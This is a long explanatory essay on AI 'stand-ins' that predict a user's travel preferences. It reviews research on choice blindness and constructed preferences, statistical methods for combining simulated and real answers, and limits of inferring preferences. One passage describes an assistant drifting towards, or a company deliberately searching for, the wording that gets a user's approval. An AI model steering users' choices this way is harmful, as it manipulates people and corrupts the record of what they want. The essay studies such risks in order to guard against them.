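Another difficulty is that Ana may not have had a preference until the assistant asked. *The Construction of Preference* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) collects decades of research on this possibility. That research began with preference reversals, in which people rank the same options differently depending on how researchers ask. For instance, Ana might choose the direct flight when she sees two flights side by side, but put a higher value on the connecting one when she prices each separately. Time pressure, framing and the complexity of the task can also change what people choose.

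There may be no neutral way to ask a person what she prefers. Each way of asking her to confirm the stand-in could produce a different answer, and the stand-in might match one answer but not another.

Some of these preferences may also be short-lived. Simon and colleagues (2007) conclude from experiments on decision-making that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand, and that these preferences don't constrain their later decisions. Ana could sincerely tell the assistant on Monday that short layovers matter most to her, then choose a flight on Friday as if they didn't.

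#### Choice blindness

People can also fail to notice when someone attributes the wrong choice to them. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

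Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when counting those they mentioned in an interview afterwards. They were no better at noticing when the two faces looked very different. They explained the choices they hadn't made with as much confidence and detail as the ones they had. Some of their reasons referred to features that only the swapped-in face had, so they could not have been reasons for the original choice. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

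The detection rate depends on the task. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 participants detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 participants detected 40.5% of changes to their ratings.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with the kind of judgement that developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people compared pairs of AI replies and picked the better one. Four times each, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked for their reasons. They did not report 91% of the swaps. One participant, who had picked a better explanation, praised the accuracy of a reply that wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

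Nine participants reported no swaps during the task but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. So an assistant can't assume that Ana agrees with a prediction just because she hasn't objected to it, since she may have noticed the error and not bothered to correct it.

These experiments probably overstate the danger for choices that matter to people. Few participants probably cared much about a stranger's face or a chatbot's reply, and Wu's page did not show the original choice. Wu cites earlier work on moral attitudes in which people noticed between a third and a half of the changes. If Ana hates overnight stops, she would probably notice a profile that lists them as a preference, but she might not notice one that lists window seats if she had picked the aisle with little thought.

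The effect can last after the question has been answered. According to Wu, other researchers found that swapping the faces people had chosen influenced their later choices, and that covertly reversing their answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote. If Ana reads a false statement in her profile, she could change in a way that makes it true.

Corrections can mislead too. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action. These mistaken rejections also changed their later preferences. So if Ana thinks she has pressed the wrong button, she may reject a prediction that was right.

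### Meeting an imitation of oneself

Someone who talks with their own stand-in may find it more persuasive than a stranger. *Social Media Clones* (2025) asked people to consider what AI clones might do on their social media accounts, and participants said they might learn from their clone's behaviour. The researchers compare this to learning by watching others, and expect a model that closely resembles the person to have more influence. The study did not measure whether clones changed anyone's behaviour.

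In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people aged 18 to 28 to name a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to become a doctor or an engineer, and to say which way they were leaning. Some participants then imagined their future without an avatar. The others talked with AI avatars portraying them 30 years older, after living with a particular choice. Each avatar had an aged version of the participant's face and a copy of their voice. Afterwards, participants again said which option they favoured.

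Participants who met only one future self moved towards the option that self had chosen. Those who met one for each option changed their minds more often than the control group, but in both directions. A further group also met a future self who had taken a third option, which the system generated from the participant's goals and values. For someone torn between medicine and engineering, this might be becoming a professor of bioengineering. People in this group were more likely than the control group to adopt a new option.

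Participants moved towards whichever option the avatar represented, which makes it hard to use such conversations to test a stand-in. If Ana talks with a stand-in that likes connections and then accepts one, that is poor evidence that the stand-in was right about her. The third option is harder to judge, because participants may have adopted it under the system's influence or because they were glad to have thought of it.

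### Helping people form preferences

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that AI agents should help people form preferences. They think most agents wrongly assume that users already know what they want and only need to be asked. Their model of users, CoPref, distinguishes three kinds of product features by what people need before they can state a preference:

- For a search feature, a question is enough. Ana knows her budget.
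- For an experience feature, people need examples. Ana may not know how long a layover she would accept until she sees some actual itineraries.
- For a credence feature, people need an explanation. Ana can't say whether she minds travelling on two separate tickets until she learns that the second airline may owe her nothing if the first flight is late.

The researchers checked this with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. The researchers counted any written preference as a success, so these figures don't show whether people would have given the same answer a week later.

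#### The CoShop benchmark

CoShop tests whether an agent can help simulated users in this way. A language model plays each user, who is based on a real person's record of buying clothes or rating films or books. The target is the last item that person bought or rated highly. At first, simulated users know only a few of the features that matter to them, and they learn of others when the agent asks the right question, shows a suitable example or gives an explanation.

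The agent has up to five turns of conversation. It then searches the catalogue and recommends five items, and the user picks one using only the preferences they have formed by that point. The agent succeeds only if the user picks the target.

Among the five models tested, the best scores in the three categories were 56% for clothes, from GPT-5.2, and 46% for films and 20% for books, both from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all the user's preferences at the start but 27.6% when it had to elicit them in conversation, so searching was not the main obstacle. Newer models may do better.

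The agents asked questions and showed examples but almost never explained a technical feature. GPT-5.2 used one in five of its questions to ask the user to confirm something they had already said. In CoPref, such questions can't help the user form a new preference. The agents also described their examples incompletely. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with full ones, GPT-4.1 mini's average score rose from 36% to 46%.

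This supports the idea that showing people more can help them choose, but the benchmark is designed so that influence works in the user's favour. A simulated user's preference always matches the target item and never changes once formed, so an agent may fail to help the user but can't talk them into wanting the wrong thing. An agent can do that to a real person, and a benchmark would need to penalise it.

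### Influence as contamination and as help

Wu thinks that influencing people's choices contaminates them as evidence. Developers use those choices to measure what people want, and if the way of asking shapes the choices, the measure is wrong in ways that more data won't correct. The objection is especially strong for stand-ins, because when Ana sees a prediction and moves her answer towards it, her answer includes some of the stand-in's error, which makes the stand-in look more accurate than it is.

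Saracay and colleagues would reply that an answer free of influence isn't always useful. If Ana has never heard of separate tickets, her first reaction to them is a guess. An assistant that recorded the guess and refused to explain would protect the measurement but fail to help her. People also ask friends and travel agents for advice, and we usually still consider the resulting choices their own.

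The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses of Ana's answer. A developer measuring the stand-in's accuracy needs her answer before she sees its prediction. To book her flight, the assistant needs the answer she would give after learning what she wants to know about the flight. The assistant can collect both answers and record them separately.

An explanation of separate tickets gives Ana information about the trip that she can check, whereas "you would take this flight" is only a model's guess about her. A change of mind based on that guess is harder to defend, though the guess could still be useful if it made her consider whether it was right. But even accurate explanations can mislead her by what they leave out if the company behind the assistant earns more from connecting flights.

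### Telling the two apart

No single answer from Ana can show how much the stand-in influenced her, but comparisons between answers can.

#### Asking before showing

The assistant could randomly split its questions into two groups. In one group, Ana answers each question before seeing the stand-in's prediction. In the other, she sees the prediction and approves or rejects it. If the stand-in matches 70% of her answers in the first group but she approves 88% of its predictions in the second, the 18-point gap is probably due to showing her the predictions. With 50 questions in each group, a gap of up to about 16 points could easily be chance.

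After Ana answers, the assistant can show her the prediction and let her change her answer. If she does, it should save both answers and ask what changed her mind. "I forgot that I have a meeting the next morning" is a better reason to use the new answer than "I suppose that does sound like me".

Even if Ana answers first, the options in the question and their order can still influence her. If people form preferences while answering, she may form one then.

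#### Deliberately wrong predictions

Another check is to mix some false predictions in with the real ones, such as the opposite of what Ana answered a month earlier. The share she lets through shows how carefully she is checking. If she approves every correct prediction, the stand-in's true accuracy is

accuracy = (*a* − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*)

Here *a* is the share of real predictions she approves and *m* is the share of false ones she approves. With *a* at 88% and *m* at 60%, the accuracy is 70%, as in the earlier example.

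The method needs many false predictions to be precise. With only 20, the measured *m* could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%, which would put the stand-in's accuracy between 80% and 40%. The method is also less reliable when people really change their minds, because a prediction that was false last month may be true now. Asking first is simpler and needs fewer questions.

False predictions can also do harm if Ana comes to believe them, as research on choice blindness suggests she might. The developer should tell her in advance that some predictions will be wrong, tell her afterwards which ones were, and never save her approval of a false prediction as a preference.

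#### Asking again later

Suppose Ana refuses an overnight stop, sees a prediction that she would accept, and changes her mind. A month later, the assistant asks again without showing a prediction. If she refuses again, the prediction probably had only a passing effect. Some answers will change anyway, as they did in Park's retest, so the developer should also repeat some questions where she never saw a prediction.

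If Ana still accepts the overnight stop a month later, her new preference has lasted, but it may still have come from the stand-in. To find out, the assistant could show her a prediction of "yes" for some overnight stops, chosen at random, and "no" for similar ones. If her later answers follow the predictions she saw, the stand-in is creating the preference. If her answers are the same either way, the preference is more likely to be her own. The false predictions in this test need the same precautions as before. The test would work better across many people than with Ana alone, because few of her trips are similar enough to compare.

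### Searching for the wording that gets a yes

These checks help only if whoever runs them wants to know what Ana thinks. A company that wants her to accept the Frankfurt connection could instead use the stand-in to work out how to persuade her, by testing a thousand descriptions of the flight on it and showing Ana only the one that most often produces a yes. If she then approved, her answer would be real, but the company would have chosen the description to get it.

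This works better the more accurately the stand-in predicts how Ana reacts to wording. Current stand-ins may be unreliable for this, since Peng's did not reproduce some well-known effects of how researchers present options. A search through a thousand wordings could find one that exploits a quirk of the language model and has no effect on Ana. But the company would lose little by trying, and it could see from her bookings which wordings worked.

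An assistant that learns to minimise rejections will come to favour whatever phrasing gets the most approvals, even if nobody intended it to influence Ana. One safeguard is to settle the wording of a question before running it on the stand-in. Another is to ask some questions in two ways, such as "Would you stop in Frankfurt to save €150?" and "Would you pay €150 more to fly direct?" If Ana says yes to both, the assistant doesn't yet know which flight she wants.

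## How a stand-in's errors enter the learned profile

Ana has answered ten questions about connecting flights, each for a different trip, and said yes to three. Her profile therefore puts her acceptance rate at 30%. But the 95% interval, the range of rates reasonably compatible with her answers, runs from about 2% to 58%, so she might still usually accept. The assistant could ask her about 90 more trips, but asking her stand-in would be much quicker.

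### Pooling real and simulated answers

The stand-in says yes to 60% of the 90 trips, or 54 of them. If the software stores those answers together with Ana's, it has 57 yeses out of 100, and her profile jumps from 30% to 57%. The usual formula for a 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the share of yeses and *n* is the number of answers. The formula now gives an interval of 47% to 67%, which is a third as wide as the one from Ana's answers alone and excludes her true rate of 30%.

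The formula allows for luck in which trips came up, but it assumes that Ana gave all 100 answers. It has no term for the difference between her and the stand-in. On average, pooling shifts the estimate by

error = *s* × (stand-in's rate − Ana's rate)

where *s* is the share of answers that are simulated. For Ana this is 0.9 × 30, or 27 percentage points. Collecting more simulated answers doesn't reduce it. With 990 of them, the estimate would be 59.7% and the interval 57% to 63%, so the software would be even more certain of the wrong value.

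Pooling can help when the stand-in is accurate. If it said yes to 35% of trips, the pooled estimate would typically be off by about 7 points, compared with 14 for Ana's ten answers alone. But those ten answers are too few to reliably distinguish a stand-in that is 5 points off from one that is 30 points off, since their interval reaches 58%.

### When the profile shapes the next stand-in

The damage grows if the developer uses the new profile to build the next stand-in. This creates a feedback loop, because that stand-in's answers then change the profile.

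A simple model shows where the loop leads. Let *p* be the acceptance rate in Ana's profile and *m* the rate among travellers in general. The stand-in mixes the two, giving the profile a weight of *a*:

stand-in's rate = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *m*

Each update combines new real answers, which reflect Ana's true rate *t*, with a share *s* of simulated ones:

new profile = (1 − *s*) × *t* + *s* × stand-in's rate

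Take *t* = 0.3, *m* = 0.7, *a* = 0.25 and *s* = 0.9, and start with a correct profile.

| Round | Stand-in's rate | Profile afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 30% |
| 1 | 60% | 57% |
| 2 | 67% | 63% |
| 3 | 68% | 64% |
| Eventually | 69% | 65% |

The profile stops moving when an update returns the value it started from. Setting the new profile equal to *p* and solving gives this fixed point:

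*p* = ((1 − *s*) × *t* + *s* × (1 − *a*) × *m*) ÷ (1 − *s* × *a*)

With these numbers it is 0.5025 ÷ 0.775, or about 65%. Software that averages each new batch with all the earlier ones would drift towards the same value, but more slowly.

A better stand-in can make the problem harder to notice. If *a* is 0.9, the first update moves the profile only from 30% to 34%, which might satisfy a developer who checked it then. Repeated updates would still take it to 49%. With no new real answers, the profile would eventually reach the population average of 70%, however much weight the stand-in gave to Ana, unless it copied her profile perfectly.

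Agreement between the stand-in and the profile doesn't show that the profile is accurate either. In the table, the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 4 while the profile keeps moving further from Ana's real preferences. Her real answers would reveal the drift, because they stay at 30%, but only if the software can tell them from the simulated ones.

The model is an illustration with invented numbers. Real stand-ins don't all move towards the population average. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, compared simulated and real choices between visual designs and found that the simulated choices were usually spread more evenly across the options. The model also assumes that Ana's true rate stays at 30%, though seeing predictions could change what she wants.

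### From answers to preferences

A profile may also record what Ana's answers imply about her preferences, such as how much a direct flight is worth to her. To work this out, the software needs a human model, which is a rule for how people's preferences lead to their choices. A common one, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close. For two flights,

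chance of choosing direct = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*βd*))

Here *d* is how much better the direct flight is for Ana, in euros, after allowing for its price, and *β* is how consistently she picks the better flight. If *β* is 0.02 and the trips are all alike, refusing 70% of connections means the direct flight is €42 better. In the pooled profile she refuses only 43%, which makes the connection €14 better, so the stand-in's error has reversed her recorded preference.

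The human model can cause errors even when every answer comes from the real person. Ana saves money on the day she books, but the layover may be a month away. If she gives next month's discomfort 70% of the weight she gives to money today, then to save €150 she will accept a layover that is as bad for her as losing €200, because it counts as only €140 (0.7 × €200) when she books. Software that assumes she weighs both equally will conclude that the layover is less bad for her than losing €150.

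#### How wrong the human model can be

Inverse reinforcement learning is the general problem of inferring what someone wants from a series of actions. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how accurate the model of the human has to be.

Hong and colleagues' negative result concerns actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observed actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but wants something very different. The squared error in the inferred preferences is more than half the largest error possible. However, the construction alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the software observed, which they consider unlikely in practice.

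Their positive result is that, under certain conditions,

error in the preferences ≤ (2 ÷ *c*) × error in the human model

The left side is the average squared error in the numbers that describe the person's preferences. The error in the human model is its average KL divergence from the person's behaviour, which measures how much worse it predicts their actions than a perfect model would. The constant *c* comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that making an option more attractive never makes someone who already prefers it switch to another. When the condition holds, improving the human model lowers the limit on the error in the preferences. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

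They then tested the relationship in simple grid mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. In some tests, the simulated players were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events. In another, they trained a program to imitate ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The error in the inferred goal fell as the human model came closer to this program's behaviour, and small errors in the model never caused very large ones in the goal. But this test used a combined imitation of ten people in place of a real person, and the software had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad.

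#### Stricter tests of the same question

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which mistakes the standard human models tolerate. If the software only needs to find the best course of action, Boltzmann rationality works for anyone who could take any action but is most likely to take the best one, even if the model gets the other probabilities wrong. If the software also has to rank all the alternatives correctly, the model tolerates only a wrong *β*. In Ana's case, halving *β* to 0.01 would raise the direct flight's advantage from €42 to €85, but the direct flight would still come first. A model that assumes people always choose the best option tolerates no mistakes.

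None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate (how much less weight a person gives to later consequences) or a wrong belief about what each action leads to. In this first paper, though, an inferred preference was either equivalent to the true one or not, so a trivial error counted the same as a serious one.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the error in inferred preferences on a scale from 0 to 1. They found that an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount rate or the consequences of actions can produce an error of 0.5, at which point the inferred preferences are almost unrelated to the real ones. Arbitrarily small differences in behaviour can also lead to very large errors.

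This last result can arise when a person is almost indifferent. Someone who books direct flights 51% of the time behaves almost exactly like someone who books them 49% of the time, but the two have opposite preferences. The scale counts this as a complete reversal because it ignores how strong the preferences are. Ana would lose little from such a mistake if she hardly cared which flight she took.

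Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong's positive result for measuring the distance between two sets of numbers, because two sets can be very close and still rank all the options in opposite orders. The result also assumes that only one set of preferences fits the data best, which is usually false.

The disagreement is partly about what standard a method should meet. Skalse and Abate's theorems rule out a general guarantee but don't show how often large errors occur. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that some of their negative results might not hold if the software could rule out many possible preferences in advance. Hong's experiments did this by leaving only one number to infer. A real traveller's profile has far more unknowns, so those experiments offer only limited reassurance about Ana.

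Some evidence suggests that a rough human model is still worth having. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared software that treated a short-sighted simulated person as Boltzmann-rational with software that allowed for short-sightedness. The first made very poor inferences, while the second often did much better, even when it assumed the wrong degree of short-sightedness. For Ana's assistant, recognising that she discounts later discomfort may therefore matter more than knowing exactly by how much.

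Simulated answers make all this harder, because researchers design human models to fit people, and a stand-in makes different mistakes. If the stand-in refused the connection 95% of the time instead of 70%, the formula would put the direct flight's advantage at €147 instead of €42. The whole difference could come from the language model answering more consistently than Ana does.

### Labelling and weighting simulated answers

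The simplest protection is to store the source with every answer. This record should show whether Ana or the stand-in answered, which version of the stand-in it was, and whether Ana had seen a prediction before she answered. If a stand-in turns out to be faulty, the developer can delete its answers and recalculate the profile. These records don't prevent errors if the software ignores them when it updates the profile.

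The software can also give simulated answers less weight. If each counts for a twentieth of a real one, Ana's 90 simulated answers count as 4.5, and the estimate falls from 57% to 39%. But a fixed weight per answer gives little protection when simulated answers are easy to generate in large numbers. With 9,000 of them, the estimate would rise to 59%.

It is safer to limit the weight of all the simulated answers together. Suppose the developer knows that the stand-in's rate is typically off by *b*, but not in which direction. However many answers the stand-in gives, the total weight that minimises the expected squared error is

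total weight, in real answers = *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *b*²

where *p* is the person's true rate. For a rate of 30% and a stand-in that is off by 30 points, this is 0.21 ÷ 0.09, or 2.3 real answers. It rises to 21 if the stand-in is off by 10 points and to 84 if it is off by 5. The developer has to estimate both *p* and *b* from real answers, so the formula is a guide to how much trust a given level of accuracy deserves.

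The size of *b* should come from the same kind of question. A stand-in that predicts Ana's seat choices to within 5 points may be much further off on overnight stops. A stand-in's accuracy on individual answers is also a poor substitute for *b*. One that refused every connection would match 70% of Ana's answers but put her acceptance rate at zero.

### Correcting the stand-in on paired questions

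If the developer can find out which way the stand-in errs, the software can correct the error instead of just giving the stand-in's answers less weight. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general method for combining a few real measurements with many predictions. Its examples come from fields such as astronomy and ecology, and *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies the method to simulated survey answers.

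For Ana, it works like this:

1. Pick ten trips at random from those the assistant wants to know about, and have both Ana and the stand-in answer for each one.

2. Subtract her average answer from the stand-in's to find out how far off it is.

3. Have the stand-in answer for the remaining trips, and subtract this error from its average.

As a formula,

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*zᵢ*) − (1/*n*) Σ (*f*(*xᵢ*) − *yᵢ*)

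Here *f* is the stand-in's answer, the *xᵢ* are the *n* trips that both Ana and the stand-in answered for, *yᵢ* is Ana's answer, and the *zᵢ* are the *N* other trips. If the stand-in's answer is 60% on both sets of trips and Ana's is 30%, the correction is 30 points and the estimate is 60 − 30, or 30%.

The correction also breaks the feedback loop. If every update uses new paired answers, the estimate will centre on 30% regardless of the previous profile.

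#### What the correction adds

The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (*f* − *y*) ÷ *n* + variance of *f* ÷ *N*)

If the stand-in gives every trip the same 60% chance, *f* never varies, and the variance of *f* − *y* equals the variance of Ana's own answers. The interval is then the same as with her ten answers alone, about 28 points either way. The correction removes the stand-in's error, but the 90 simulated answers add no information.

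A stand-in that varies can make matters worse. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by adding a weight, *λ*:

estimate = Ana's average + *λ* × (stand-in's average on the other trips − its average on the paired trips)

When *λ* is 0, only Ana's answers count, and when it is 1, the result is the original formula. The software chooses the value of *λ* that should make the estimate most precise. A constant stand-in can't help because both of its averages are 60%, so the part in brackets is zero for any value of *λ*.

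The table shows the approximate size of the interval, in points either way, for four invented stand-ins with 10 paired trips and 90 others.

| What the stand-in does | Full weight (*λ* = 1) | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every trip a 60% chance | 28 | 28 |
| Says yes to 60% of trips at random | 43 | 28 |
| Says yes to every trip Ana would accept and three-sevenths of the rest | 30 | 24 |
| Says yes to every trip Ana would accept and one-seventh of the rest | 21 | 18 |

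The third stand-in also says yes to 60% of trips, but it helps because its answers correlate with Ana's. Even the fourth, which is right on 90% of trips, leaves an uncertainty of 18 points. The last column assumes the best weight, which in practice the software would have to estimate from ten answers.

#### What can go wrong

The paired trips have to be a random sample of the trips that the estimate covers. An assistant that chooses questions for their expected information gain will ask mostly about difficult cases, where the stand-in's error may differ considerably from its error elsewhere, so the assistant also needs to ask some questions at random.

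The stand-in also must not have seen the answers used to correct it. If Ana's ten answers are already in its prompt, it may repeat them. It will then seem to have no error on those trips, and the software will leave its 60% on the others uncorrected.

Keeping some answers back for the correction leaves fewer for building the stand-in. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) introduced a version that uses the same answers for both purposes, and it gave more precise results than setting some aside for training. The developer could split Ana's ten answers into five pairs, build five stand-ins that each leave out a different pair, and check each stand-in on the pair it left out.

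Finally, the method corrects only an average, so the stand-in will be just as bad as before at predicting which connections Ana refuses.

### When simulated answers can replace real ones

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, used this method to test whether stand-ins let researchers collect fewer human answers. They call stand-ins statistically substitutable if a smaller human sample plus simulated answers gives a valid estimate at least as precise as the one from the full human sample.

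The answer depends on *ρ*, the correlation between real and simulated answers. At best, simulated answers can reduce the variance of the estimate by

*ρ*² ÷ (1 + *n*/*N*)

With a very large number of simulated answers, this comes to *ρ*². To offset losing 10% of the human sample, *ρ*² must exceed 0.10, which means a correlation above about 0.32.

Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation for 12 experiments in Twin-2K-500, using the stand-in answers published with the data. Each experiment compares people who saw different versions of a question. They first subtracted each version's average, so that the correlation measured only how well the stand-ins predicted who answered above or below it. The table gives five of the results, with effects in standard deviations.

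| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in stand-ins | Correlation | Largest possible reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion dominance | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 | 6.7% |
| Myside bias | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 | 2.9% |
| Framing | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0.0% |
| Anchoring | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 | 0.0% |
| Allais | 0.53 | None | Undefined | 0.0% |

The median correlation was 0.028, and only two of the 12 were above 0.10. In the framing experiment, the stand-ins reproduced the human effect fairly well but gave almost no information about which people differed from the average. In the proportion dominance experiment, they got the direction of the effect wrong but were the most informative about individuals. In the Allais experiment, they gave the same answer for everyone who saw the same version, so, like Ana's constant stand-in, they could add no information about individuals.

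The researchers then supposed that each study had reached only 90% of its planned sample and tried to make up the rest with simulated answers. This failed in all 500 attempts for each experiment. When the planned study was much smaller and reached 114 of its 128 people, it worked in 17.8% of attempts for proportion dominance, 3.0% for myside bias and at most 1.0% for the others. Even the successful attempts for proportion dominance reduced the variance by an average of only 2.9%, while making up for 14 missing people takes a reduction of about 11%. Many of these successes probably came from samples in which the correlation looked higher than it was by chance.

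Many of these experiments have little to do with the stand-ins' profiles, so Wang and colleagues also tried a subject where the profiles should be more useful. They used an earlier study of 1,056 Democrats and Republicans that measured how much each party overestimates the other's hostility. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, had an average correlation of 0.222. The largest reduction in variance for any model was 6.9%, even when the researchers used the whole study to set the weight.

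Real answers were much better at correcting the models' averages than at making the simulated answers informative. The researchers used answers from the study to correct predictions for a different group, the Twin-2K participants. Using 500 real answers cut the gap between GPT-4.1 mini's averages and the study's from 46.6 points to 3.5. But when the software also estimated the weight from the real answers, the resulting estimates were often less precise than estimates from those answers alone. Nobody had asked the Twin-2K participants these questions, so the small gap doesn't prove that the corrected averages were right for them.

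The results may be too pessimistic for a personal assistant, because they concern differences between people. To estimate how often Ana accepts connections, a stand-in only has to predict which trips she is more likely to accept, and knowing what travellers in general dislike would help.

The assistant would still have to measure the correlation for Ana. In the table of invented examples, the third stand-in has a correlation of 0.53 with her. If ten paired answers gave that figure, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.87. Fifty pairs would narrow the range to 0.30–0.71, but by then Ana would have answered 50 questions, and the assistant would have less need of the stand-in. A developer could measure the correlation on other users instead, though it may be lower for someone with unusual preferences.

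## What imitation cannot reveal about preferences

Even if Ana's stand-in were perfect, the assistant could still book flights that are bad for her. A perfect stand-in would accept and refuse the same connections she would, and answer every question as she would, in every possible situation. But what Ana does depends on what she wants, what she believes and how well she chooses, and a perfect copy of her behaviour doesn't separate the three.

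### Dislike or misjudgement

Ana refuses a connection that would save her €100. The true chance of missing it is 2%, and missing it would cost her €1,500 for a new ticket and a lost day of work. The table gives two explanations for her refusal.

| | She dislikes connections | She misjudges the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort of the layover | €140 | €20 |
| Chance of missing the flight, as she sees it | 2% | 10% |
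| Total cost of connecting, as she sees it | €170 | €170 |
| True total cost | €170 | €50 |

Whether she dislikes connections or misjudges their risk, she refuses one like this unless it saves more than €170, so the same simulated user would imitate her perfectly in either case. Refusing is right if she dislikes connections, but if she misjudges the risk, it costs her €50, and a good assistant would tell her the real odds.

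The stand-in can help because it also predicts what Ana would do after hearing that the chance is 2%. If she would still refuse, she probably dislikes connections. If she would accept, she was probably wrong about the risk. But this inference assumes that people choose better when they know more. Somebody could claim instead that Ana would accept only because she felt ashamed to refuse after hearing the statistic, and that she will hate the trip. Watching her for longer can't refute this claim, because the same explanation can be applied to her next choice.

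### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this problem into a theorem. They describe a person with two functions. The reward function *R* scores every action in every situation from −1 to 1, by how much the person wants it. The planner *p* is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including skill, false beliefs and biases. Together they explain the person's behaviour *π* if

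*p*(*R*) = *π*

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the software already has a complete *π*, which amounts to having a perfect stand-in. Even then, the software can't rule out any reward function. For any *R*, the equation holds with a planner that always outputs what the person actually does, regardless of *R*.

Here are five explanations that all fit everything Ana does.

| What Ana wants | How she chooses | What an assistant should then do |
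|---|---|---|
| Some balance of comfort, money and punctuality | Fairly well, with some mistakes | Help her and correct the mistakes |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | Anything, since no flight is better than another |
| Exactly what she does at each moment | Perfectly | Copy her, mistakes included |
| Anything except what she does | As badly as possible | Avoid whatever she would do |
| The reverse of the first row | Fairly well, but aiming for the worst result | Book the flights that the first row ranks lowest |

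Researchers studying misspecified human models assumed a particular rule for how people choose and examined how wrong it could be, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann assume no rule. More data can't resolve the resulting ambiguity about preferences, because the software already has all possible data.

An assistant that treats every explanation of a person's behavior as possible also can't avoid the risk of a large loss by being cautious. Whatever it does, its expected loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. Suppose Ana wants one of two flights and the assistant has no idea which. Always booking the same one risks the full loss, and tossing a coin still gives an expected loss of half that.

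#### Why simplicity doesn't help

The usual way to deal with too many explanations is to prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. On this measure, the explanations in the second, third and fourth rows of the table are among the simplest that fit:

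1. Take the program for any explanation of Ana's behaviour. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns it into a program for the behaviour itself.

2. Another short instruction turns a program for the behaviour into one of the odd explanations. For the third row, the instruction gives one point to whatever Ana does and none to anything else.

3. The odd explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation of any kind.

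The fifth row is about as simple as the first, since it only adds two minus signs.

The first row, which most people would consider right, is probably more complex than the strange ones, because a full version would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. An account of Ana would have to include how strongly such numbers affect her and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

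Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last part as a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. Proving it would require a formal definition of a reasonable explanation, and such a definition would probably solve the original problem. Their result also depends on the programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the right explanation is a single character. They exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations have short programs.

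### How people manage anyway

People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. If Ana panics about a two-hour layover, her friends will conclude that she worries too much, not that she wants nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation. These "normative assumptions" include beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Software that made the same assumptions could discard the odd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of assumptions would be enough, with data supplying the rest.

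One candidate is the assumption that people usually understand one another correctly. This is plausible because, if people use much the same mental processes to understand themselves and others, a friend's view of Ana will often match her own. Language models are trained on text that contains many judgements of this kind, so a stand-in for Ana built on such a model may describe her worry much as a friend would.

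But people don't always agree on why someone acted as they did. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Shared assumptions are also likely to work worst for people with unusual tastes. For example, the profile of a traveller who enjoys nine hours alone in an airport might treat the long wait as a mistake to correct.

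The assistant can also ask Ana for her reasons. "I'm afraid I'll miss it" and "I hate airports" support different columns of the first table. But her answer is one more piece of behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. Her answer may also be wrong, since participants in the choice blindness experiments gave reasons for choices they had never made. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. In one study they cite, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after the researchers argued for the other one.

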